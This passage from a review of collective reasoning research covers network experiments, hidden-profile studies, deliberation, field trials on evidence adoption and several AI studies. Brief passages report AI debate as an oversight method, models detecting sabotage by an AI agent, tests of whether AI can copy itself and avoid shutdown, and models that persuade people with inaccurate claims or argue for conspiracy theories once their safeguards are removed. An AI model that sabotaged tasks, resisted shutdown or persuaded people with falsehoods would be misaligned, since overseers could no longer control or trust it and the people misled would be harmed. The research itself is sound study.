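Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, studied this reluctance in groups of 18. They compared seven networks and told participants which one they were in. Each participant used a clue that was right 70 percent of the time to guess whether the answer was white or blue. She then saw her neighbours' guesses and guessed again, and the game went on until nobody had changed her guess for three rounds.

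In one network, nine people could all see each other, and the other nine could see only one member of that group, the gatekeeper, who saw everybody. If everyone's first guess followed their own clue, the gatekeeper then knew all 18 clues, and siding with the majority of them would make her right about 96 percent of the time. The nine outsiders should therefore have copied her second guess, but they often kept their own. They had some reason for caution, because gatekeepers tended to stick to their first guess when most of the group disagreed with it. But the outsiders copied far less than the gatekeepers' actual mistakes justified.

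Agranov and colleagues suspected a lack of trust. In further games they gave the gatekeeper no clue of her own to favour, and told everyone so. This eliminated more than 70 percent of the errors that gatekeepers had made when they started out in the minority, and people who disagreed with the gatekeeper copied her more often. The result gives some support to O'Connor and Weatherall's suggestion that researchers whom neither side distrusts should review the evidence in a polarised field. But everyone in the experiment knew that the gatekeeper had no prior opinion, which is rarely true of a scientist who knows enough to review a dispute.

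Of the seven networks, the complete one combined people's information best, which seems to conflict with Dasaratha and He's finding that dense links do harm. The results probably differ because Agranov's participants all made a first guess before seeing anyone else's, and more than 92 percent of those guesses followed the private clue. Everyone in the complete network could therefore start by learning from 17 nearly independent opinions. Sparse links can also do harm. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) found that larger groups with fewer local links were less likely to agree on the correct action when the evidence was unevenly distributed, because small pockets of people held on to wrong beliefs.

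### From short games to research fields

These experiments leave out much of what shapes opinion in a research field. Lorenz and colleagues, for example, deliberately excluded competition, group pressure and authority, so that only information could change people's minds. This makes the errors found in these experiments more significant, because participants counted repeated opinions twice and ignored better-informed neighbours even when they had no reputation to protect and earned money for being right. Scientists have more time than these participants to trace a claim's source, but they also have far more claims to check.

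The findings about which network is best are harder to apply to science. Brackbill and Centola's participants could see at once which model was better, while scientists may argue for years about which approach is best. Researchers who cannot tell may fall back on the most popular one. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, agents who copy the most popular solution do better in an efficient network, but they adopt it only after checking that it beats their own, which these researchers cannot do.

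Which network is better also depends on how soon an answer is needed. By the eighth round of Brackbill and Centola's competition, 58 percent of the people in the circles had a better model than anyone in the matching efficient network. If a round stands for a study that takes a year, a field would wait eight years for that advantage, and a government that needed an answer within two years would do better with the efficient network.

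The Network Dynamics Group, Centola's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, compared clinicians who shared information in structured networks with clinicians who reflected alone. In the networks, the worst clinicians improved significantly and the best did not get worse. Becker's result therefore seems to extend to experts, at least when they judge separate cases. It may not extend to a research field's decisions about which questions to work on and for how long.

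Shared answers are more useful when people have first committed to their own, and communities can act on this finding without knowing which network suits them. A journal could ask reviewers to submit their verdicts before showing them anyone else's, and advisers on a panel could write down their estimates before they meet.

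## Experiments: what discussion and argument change

People who discuss a question can share facts and reasons as well as answers. This should help most when each person knows something the others don't. Psychologists study that situation with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the right answer only if its members share what each of them alone knows.

### Facts that only one person knows

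Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol sit on a hospital committee that has to choose between two drugs. Of eleven equally important facts, seven favour drug A and four favour drug B. All three people know the four facts for B and the same one fact for A. Each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. So each arrives knowing three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B.

If the three members discuss only what they all know, they count four facts for B and one for A, and choose the worse drug with more confidence than before. If each member mentioned just one private fact, all three would know five facts for A and four for B.

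Private facts are less likely to come up than shared ones, even if nobody is biased. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all three know goes unmentioned only if all three omit it, so its chance of coming up is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, compared with 30 percent for a private fact. On average, the committee will hear 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A. If members also prefer to mention facts that support their current choice, B's lead grows.

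In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this reasoning on students who met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member had read everything, 83 percent of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In 38 other groups, each member had read only two of his eight good points, though together the members had read all eight. Only 18 percent of those groups chose him.

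The researchers had told the students that other members might have information they lacked. In groups where the facts steered everyone towards the same rival, support for that rival still rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent after it. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if the facts split their members between two rivals, since disagreement might draw out more information, but those groups did no better.

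Many later studies found the same result, and in 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in a meta-analysis. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on hidden profiles among AI agents, the meta-analysis found that groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about private ones. Groups with a hidden profile were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

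Part of the remedy is to get private facts into the discussion. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended on how many of these facts it discussed, not on how much it said about facts everyone knew. But hearing the facts may not be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people misleading information about job candidates and then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Most still missed the best candidate, although no group rushed or pressured them. People seem to judge new facts in light of the choice they have already made.

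### When someone can show the answer

The students choosing a president could not prove that one candidate was best. Groups do much better on problems where a person who sees the answer can demonstrate it. The best-known example is a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

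Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, since the rule allows a consonant to be paired with any number.

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this puzzle to 143 students. Nine percent of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of the 20 groups of five or six. A majority vote would have made the groups do worse than individuals, since most members start out wrong. If 9 percent of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 43 percent of groups of six will include such a person, so one member convincing the others would not fully explain the groups' success. This estimate is rough, because only 32 students worked alone. If the true rate were 20 percent, about 74 percent of groups would include a solver, and persuasion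 alone could explain the result.

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber draw partly on such findings to argue that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so that people could persuade others and avoid being persuaded too easily. This would explain why people who reason alone look mostly for support for what they already think. A person trying to persuade needs arguments for her own side and can leave the objections to her listeners. The theory predicts that people will hold other people's arguments to a higher standard than their own.

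An experiment in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) supports this prediction. Participants gave arguments for their answers to logic problems, then judged arguments presented as someone else's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the argument they had given minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

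Critics accept much of this evidence but not the evolutionary conclusion. In his reply, *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing* (2011), Jonathan Evans argues that people also reason to imagine possible futures and choose between them, which they can do alone. The puzzle shows that groups are good at recognising a valid argument, but they might be good at it whatever reasoning first evolved to do, so the puzzle can't settle this dispute.

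Argument can fail to help with hidden profiles. One-sided arguers do no harm if someone argues each side, but everybody on Ann's committee prefers B, so nobody has a reason to argue for A. The participants in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's study also judged other people's information badly, which fits the theory less well. They may have done so because a list of a candidate's merits contains nothing as decisive as the explanation of why the 7 matters.

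Merely believing that a problem has a definite answer may help a group solve it. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery whose clues formed a hidden profile. Groups that thought they had enough evidence to solve the case found the culprit more often than groups that thought they could only judge which suspect was most likely. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) gave groups a hidden profile about three candidates for a university post. They told participants that exactly one candidate was right for the job and that every attribute counted equally. Of the 44 groups they analysed, 23 chose correctly, which is far more than 18 percent, though the tasks differed in other ways too.

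### Small groups within a large crowd

Numerical estimates lie between these extremes, because people can give reasons for an answer but can't prove it. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people in an auditorium eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

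The average of four groups' answers had 49 percent less error than the average of the independent first guesses of all 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete answer sheets. One or two groups did no better than the same number of people guessing independently. The advantage came from combining discussion within groups with independence between them. Discussion made the answers of each group's members more alike, as in the Zurich experiment where students saw each other's guesses, but it moved different groups in different directions, so the groups' errors could still cancel out.

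A second chance to think does not explain the improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3 percent on questions that people had not discussed. The groups also did not simply average their guesses or defer to the most confident person, because their answers were more accurate than those from any of seven such rules. The comparison is with the crowd's mean, though, which a few enormous guesses can distort, so the median might be harder to beat.

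Navajas and colleagues had no record of what the groups said. When they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people, participants reported that they had mostly shared arguments, but people can be wrong about how they reached a decision. In a follow-up, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) moved the discussions to online chatrooms and kept the transcripts. One question was how many steps there are inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires (there are 206). Some groups shared their initial guesses and settled on a number in between. Others broke the problem down. They reasoned, for example, that the Obelisk is as tall as a 20-floor building with about 15 steps per floor, which makes 300, and then lowered this to 250.

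Among 125 groups of four, those that broke problems down more had somewhat smaller errors, although their members had not started out more accurate. To test whether the method caused the improvement, the researchers randomly assigned 30 groups to break problems down and 30 others to share and combine their guesses. The groups told to break problems down had smaller errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their answers beat 73 percent of their members' initial guesses, compared with 63 percent in the groups that shared guesses. The effect is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Because every group received one instruction or the other, the experiment can't show whether breaking problems down helped or sharing guesses did harm.

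In a third experiment, 160 people were taught the method, half working alone and half in groups of four. Both halves improved on the questions they worked through, but those in groups improved about twice as much. This fits both Mercier and Sperber's view that reasoning works best between people and Evans's reply that it has some use to a person alone.

### Debate in front of a judge

A group that agrees too early can appoint someone to argue each side. AI safety researchers have proposed a version of this for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The researchers hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to refute.

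Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For one question, judges had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic flight or had only supported exploratory research. About half the judges in each experiment began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing answers. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

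Judges who read a debate improved from 41 percent correct to 58 percent. Judges who instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, which was false half the time, went from 51 percent to 49 percent and became more confident. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the judges who read debates started below that, so part of their gain may have been a return to that level.

Carro and colleagues also calculated what small groups of these judges would have decided by voting. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave the best result, a rise from 46 to 65 percent. Discussing the debate after reading it did not improve the result (63 percent before, 62 after). Perhaps the debate had already supplied the arguments a discussion would have produced.

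AI judges gained less, though the paper's title slightly overstates this. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. The larger models had little room to improve because they probably knew most of the answers from their training. The researchers therefore also told AI judges to adopt a true or a false general belief beforehand. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 60 percent but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's score. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following that instruction.

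When three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved with discussion, from 58 to 64 percent. Those judges also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety mattered.

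### AI models that deliberate together

Models that look for an answer together, without assigned sides, have done better. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) through the same stages as the human groups. The models answered alone and then exchanged short messages until they agreed, for at most ten rounds. They did this on four tasks:

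| Task | Groups' agreed answers, compared with averaging the models' independent answers | Did one model alone beat the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting discs in a jar (14 photographs) | Squared error 16% lower, on a logarithmic scale | Yes, Gemini |
| Judging papers submitted to an AI conference (100 papers) | Error lower by a quarter of a standard deviation | Yes, Claude |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent (25 cases) | More accurate in 19 cases | Not clearly |
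| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup (44 events) | More accurate in 31 events | Yes, Gemini |

The World Cup result is the most impressive, because the outcomes did not exist yet. The groups' forecasts were about as accurate as betting market prices, although the models had no news from the previous year. But in three of the four tasks, the best model would have done better alone. Nobody could have picked that model in advance from its results on the other tasks, since Gemini was best at counting discs and worst at spotting sabotage. Deliberation is therefore useful mainly when people don't know which model to trust.

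When the three members were copies of one model, deliberation did not help on either of the two tasks where the researchers tried this. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they have little to correct in one another. Human groups have no exact counterpart, but the finding agrees with the result for panels of identical judges.

The models in these tasks all saw the same material, and groups of models do much worse when each has a fact the others lack. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups chose correctly 30 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for single models that had all the facts. The models could use a private fact once someone had mentioned it, but they seldom asked what the others knew, and larger groups did worse. A simple set of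 rules for sharing information improved the results substantially.

Li and colleagues also gave three of these tasks to people. With all the facts in hand, people were right 60 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 73 percent. When the facts were spread across a group, people were right 38 percent of the time after discussion and GPT-4.1 23 percent. On these tasks, people were better than GPT-4.1 at getting facts from one another, though worse at weighing them.

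### Arguing about AI risk

Disagreements about the future of AI are hard to settle by discussion, because nobody can demonstrate the answer and most of the evidence is already public. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams, where they tried to persuade each other.

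They barely succeeded. At the end, the median expert on AI gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

One possible explanation was that participants had not engaged closely enough with the other side. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports on its 22 participants, 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

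The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two sides by only about one point. If people disagree about how the world will respond to powerful AI over several decades, a single test result before 2030 may give both sides only weak evidence, so the small expected change need not mean that either side was stubborn.

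The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. When asked how likely AI was to cause a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm rather than whether it could.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy on short-term questions had little relation to their views on long-term risk. The results so far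 give little reason to trust one group's estimate for 2100 over the other's.

### Persuasion by AI

AI systems can change people's minds in conversation and help groups agree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that collects people's opinions and drafts a statement the group might endorse. In studies with more than 5,700 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the system is designed to produce statements that people will endorse, so these results do not show that the groups came any closer to the truth.

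In the largest study of one-to-one persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and a well-chosen instruction made it up to 27 percent more so. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered much less. The models persuaded best when they filled their messages with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 460,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

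People in such a conversation are in a worse position than the groups that solved Wason's puzzle. They can tell whether an argument is coherent, but they can't check dozens of claims while they talk, and nobody argues the other side. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study had the same difficulty when they questioned a single AI.

Requiring a persuader to be accurate can give the truth an advantage. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The standard version had similar effects. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at convincing people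 of conspiracy theories.

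## Field trials: what makes officials and doctors use evidence

Laboratory experiments on groups end when the participants settle on an answer. Adoption comes later, when a mayor or a doctor acts differently because of what she has learned. For a long time, the best evidence about adoption came from watching who took up a new practice and when.

In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how a new antibiotic, tetracycline, spread among doctors in four Illinois towns. They asked the doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice, discussed cases with and saw socially, and used pharmacy records to find when each doctor first prescribed the drug. Doctors named by many colleagues started earlier, and in the first months doctors with ties to each other tended to start at about the same time. The study, published as *Medical Innovation* in 1966, became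 a standard example of a practice spreading through personal contact.

In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data to allow for how heavily drug companies advertised in medical journals each month, which the original analysis had left out. The apparent influence of colleagues disappeared. A campaign that reaches every doctor will lead friends to adopt a drug at similar times even if they never discuss it. The reanalysis does not prove that colleagues had no influence, and a 2011 study of another drug, co-written by Van den Bulte, did find signs of it after allowing for marketing. But researchers who only observe can never be sure they have thought of every common cause, so field trials choose at random who receives the information.

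### Where the 17 years come from

People who write about this subject often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The usual source is a paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), which added up estimates for separate stages:

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Submission to acceptance by a journal | 0.5 |
| Acceptance to publication | 0.6 |
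| Publication to listing in databases | 0.3 |
| Listing to mention in reviews, guidelines and textbooks | 6.0 |
| Mention to use | 9.3 |
| Total | 16.7 |

The last stage is the longest, and its length is estimated the least directly. Balas and Boren looked at nine procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography, and estimated that use grew by about 3.2 percentage points a year after a landmark trial. At that rate, a procedure reaches half of the patients who should have it in 15.6 years. Subtracting the 6.3 years already counted for databases and textbooks leaves 9.3 years for the last stage.

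The 17-year estimate runs from when a paper is submitted to when half of the eligible patients benefit, and nobody followed a single discovery through that whole period. A review by Morris, Wooding and Grant, *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), found that other estimates also cluster around 17 years. Those estimates use different start and end points, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An average delay also does not show whether spread, persuasion or adoption was the slow step.

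### Telling mayors what works

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether politicians act on research when someone brings it to them. Brazilian mayors control much of local policy, and thousands of them attend conventions run by a national association of municipalities. At the 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818 municipalities, to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue.

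A local presenter explained what an impact evaluation is and described studies of a simple policy, sending taxpayers a reminder letter. She gave the effect sizes (the main estimate was a 12 percent increase in compliance) and showed an example letter. Effective letters stated the deadline, mentioned fines and audits, and said that most people pay on time. Mayors left with a printed summary.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. About 32 percent of municipalities in the control group were using reminders, and the share was roughly 4 points higher in the invited group. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors had attended the session, so dividing the difference by the attendance rate gives an estimated effect of about 10 points for those who came. The 95 percent confidence interval for that effect is wide, from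 about zero to 21 points.

The mayors' tax officials reported an equally large increase in use of the letters, which suggests that the mayors were not just claiming to use them to please the researchers. The officials also had more accurate beliefs about the letters' effect, so the information had probably reached the tax department from the mayor's office. Use of financial incentives for paying taxes did not change, which makes it less likely that the session had merely reminded mayors that taxes matter.

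It is harder to say which part of the session worked, because the mayors received evidence, an idea, a template and the implicit endorsement of an association they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation alone might have worked as well. To separate these effects, a trial would have to give some mayors the template without the studies.

### How officials weigh a study

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, about half of them mayors, to predict how much a programme for young children would raise test scores where they lived. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a study had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36. Nearly everyone offered something, so officials' indifference does not explain why so little research gets used.

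On average, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way toward the study's result. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read about a study that found 0.1 would move to 0.3. More than a quarter gave the same estimate as before, though some of them may have changed their minds by too little for the answer scale to record.

How far they should have moved depends on how precise the study was. For estimates with bell-shaped uncertainty, Bayes' rule gives

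new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

k = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of study's result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 5 points. If the study's variance is also 1, k is one half and her new estimate should be 4. If the study is less precise and has a variance of 4, k is one fifth and she should move only to 3.4.

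Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this on 400 people, most of them recruited at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at workshops the two banks ran. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly officials who ran programmes or advised on them, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants said how likely they thought each possible effect of a programme was, saw hypothetical results, and then gave their estimates again. The researchers randomly varied the width of the confidence intervals and whether the results included one well above or well below the participant's estimate.

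Participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. Given the same starting beliefs and evidence, someone with both biases could expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would, and her range of likely values would be 31 percent narrower. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but started out more optimistic and more certain. The two groups' biases in learning were not significantly different, so training in research does not seem to correct them.

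Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among the Brazilian officials. Their test was weaker because the larger studies they used had also found the smaller effects, so good and bad news came from studies of different sizes. Vivalt and Coville randomised the news itself, but their participants had less reason to care about invented data. The two papers agree more on how people respond to precision. Brazilian officials gave more weight to large studies, but not nearly enough. By a rough Bayesian calculation, they should have given a study of 1,420 children in Colombia about 11 times the weight of a study of 130 in Jamaica, but they gave it less than twice as much.

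Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study updated their beliefs more in line with Bayes' rule when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. But a sample size doesn't show whether a study could separate cause from coincidence. Nakajima (2021) gave American education officials a choice between studies and found that they preferred large ones from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research. So they might have found the original tetracycline study as persuasive as a trial.

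### Cities that already had the evidence

Unlike the Brazilian mayors, who had to rely on research from elsewhere, many American cities have run their own trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. Most trials tested a kind of message that the city had not sent before, but some tested a change to an existing one, such as a simpler version of the usual letter about unpaid traffic fines. The messages were cheap, city staff helped to design them, and lawyers and managers approved them before the trial began. These conditions should make it unusually easy for cities to adopt what the trials show to work.

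DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, contacted the departments responsible for 73 of these trials, run in 30 cities from 2015 to 2019. The departments had since used a tested message from only 27 percent of the trials. They adopted messages that produced a statistically significant improvement only slightly more often (30 percent) than messages that had no effect or did harm (25 percent). Adoption rose somewhat with the size of the effect, from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 38 percent in the top third, but this increase could be due to chance.

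Having the right people helped a little. Where a staff member who had worked on the trial was still in the department, the adoption rate was 33 percent, compared with 19 percent where everyone involved had left. This difference could also be chance. By far the best predictor was whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial. The percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report imply the following numbers of adoptions:

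| | Significant improvement | No significant improvement | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to an existing message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 14 of 21 |
| New messages | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 | 6 of 52 |

Cities kept nearly every proven improvement to letters they already sent, but almost none of the proven new letters. This difference doesn't show in the overall figures because most of the trials tested new messages. The apparent effect of evidence on existing messages is uncertain because the top row includes so few trials, but the gap between the rows is too large to be due to chance.

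Whether a trial used a new or existing message was not random, so something else could explain the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues found that the gap was about the same for emails and texts, so postage was not the reason. It also appeared among trials within the same city, so it did not arise simply because some cities are better run. Officials had not forgotten their results either, since 14 of the 15 who brought them up remembered them correctly.

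They favour organisational inertia as the explanation. If a department sends a letter every year, someone already has the job of sending it, and adopting the better version means changing a file. A new letter needs someone to send it, a date and a place in the budget. Cities that failed to adopt a new message sent nothing at all. Officials said it would help most if their leaders made the work a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders last.

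The messages that cities adopted improved the outcomes they targeted, such as the share of people paying on time, by an estimated average of 0.9 percentage points across all 73 trials. If cities had adopted every message that worked, the average would have been 2.7 points. These figures leave out indirect benefits, since some departments used the ideas in other messages or ran further trials. They did this more often when the original trial had gone well, so a department that seems to have ignored a result may still have learned from it.

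The same pattern may be present in Brazil. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data from the mayors' experiment and estimated that the session was much more persuasive in municipalities that already sent a tax letter. But a different model, in which some municipalities adopted the letter and its recommended wording together, fits the data about as well, so the estimate is only weak evidence for the pattern. In a study of 41 innovations funded by the US aid agency, those that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, though they may also have been cheaper.

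### Feedback and respected colleagues

Doctors have taken part in far more trials of this kind than officials have. One common method, audit and feedback, measures what a doctor does and shows her how it compares with a standard or with her colleagues' work. A doctor who already knows she should test her ulcer patients for *H. pylori* might learn, for example, that she tests only 40 percent of them while the best doctors nearby test 90 percent.

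*Audit and feedback* (2026), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, covers 292 studies published up to June 2020. On average, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed recommended practice by 6.2 percentage points. The median gain was 2.7 points, and a quarter of the outcomes showed no gain or a loss. The average is higher partly because a few programmes worked very well and partly because it gives large studies more weight. A hospital that introduces feedback should probably expect a gain nearer the median unless it has reason to think its programme is unusually good.

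According to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, the median was 7 points in the 2003 version of the review. It was 4.3 points in a later version with 140 trials. Changes in method may explain some of the fall. But hundreds of trials have not produced a reliably stronger treatment, perhaps because many compared feedback with no feedback instead of comparing different kinds of feedback.

Comparing the trials gives some clues. Gains were larger when doctors had more room to improve, saw their own figures instead of their team's, and received a plan for what to do next. Comparing doctors with top performers was associated with larger gains, but comparing them with the average was not. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. Most of these clues come from differences between trials that researchers did not assign at random, so a hospital that repeated its feedback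 may have had a harder problem to begin with.

Feedback also worked better when it involved a local colleague whom the recipient knew. Other trials test the influence of colleagues directly by recruiting opinion leaders, whom their colleagues find credible and trustworthy, to promote a practice through informal teaching or visits. In 2011 Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues reviewed 18 such studies and found a median gain of 12 points. The updated Cochrane review, *Local opinion leaders* (2019), found a median gain of 10.8 points, with the middle half of results between 3.5 and 14.6.

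These gains look much larger than those from feedback, but the two reviews cover different trials, with different practices and starting points, and many of the trials combined opinion leaders with other measures. Eccles and colleagues also complained that most studies did not clearly describe what the leader did. The trials support part of what Coleman, Katz and Menzel believed, since researchers assigned the opinion leaders' influence at random and practice changed. They don't show whether colleagues supplied better information, reassurance or a sense of what was expected.

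### When one contact is not enough

A person can catch a cold or hear news from a single contact. Trying an unfamiliar treatment may take contact with several people who have already adopted it, because it is risky or because nobody wants to be the only one doing it. Sociologists call this complex contagion. Complex contagion reverses some of the usual advice about networks.

Suppose each of 100 doctors will try a treatment only after two colleagues have done so. The doctors form a ring, and each knows the two nearest on either side. Ann and Bob, who are neighbours, start using the treatment. Carol, on Bob's other side, knows them both and follows. Dan, next to Carol, knows Bob and Carol, so he follows too, and the treatment spreads around the whole ring. If each doctor instead had four contacts chosen at random, Ann and Bob would have mostly different contacts, each of whom would know only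 one user, and the treatment would probably spread no further. News would spread faster in the random network, because a doctor needs to hear it from only one contact and the links reach across the whole group.

Damon Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He placed 1,528 people in online health networks. Each person had a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" and received a message whenever one of them joined a certain health forum. In clustered networks, as in the ring, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies. This was rare in the random networks, where people had just as many buddies. About 54 percent of people joined the forum in the clustered networks, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and joining spread about four times as fast. People were more likely to join after a second message than after only one.

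Random assignment makes this strong evidence that clustering helped. But registering for a forum takes a few minutes, and a forum is more attractive if one's buddies are in it, whereas a drug works equally well whoever else prescribes it. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), by Lori Beaman and three colleagues, reports a trial of a more demanding decision in 200 villages in Malawi. The researchers trained two farmers per village in a new planting method. In some villages they chose the pair with a model of complex contagion, which favours two people with contacts in common, and in others the local agricultural adviser chose. The method spread further where the researchers had used the model, and the results suggested that most farmers needed to learn from more than one person.

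Other work suggests limits to the advice to cluster. Johan Ugander and colleagues found in *Structural diversity in social contagion* (2012) that people invited to join Facebook responded to how many separate groups their contacts there belonged to, and hardly to the number of contacts. Several friends from one office had little more effect than one. The study was observational, but it suggests that confirmation from independent sources can matter more than repetition. Mathematically, random links can again spread a practice faster if people who usually need two contacts occasionally adopt after one, because each of these adoptions starts a new cluster elsewhere.

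A health service introducing a treatment might do better to train several doctors in one department than one doctor in each of several hospitals. But clustering also helps bad practices spread, because a doctor who adopts a treatment after seeing two colleagues use it would do so whether or not it works.

### Barriers that information leaves standing

Information changed policy in Brazil because the mayors already wanted more revenue, had the power to send letters, and could do so cheaply with a template. Before they received the information, many of them had lacked a reason to think that letters worked. Feedback instead tells doctors about their own conduct, and the modest gains from it suggest that ignorance of their own conduct is only part of the reason they depart from good practice.

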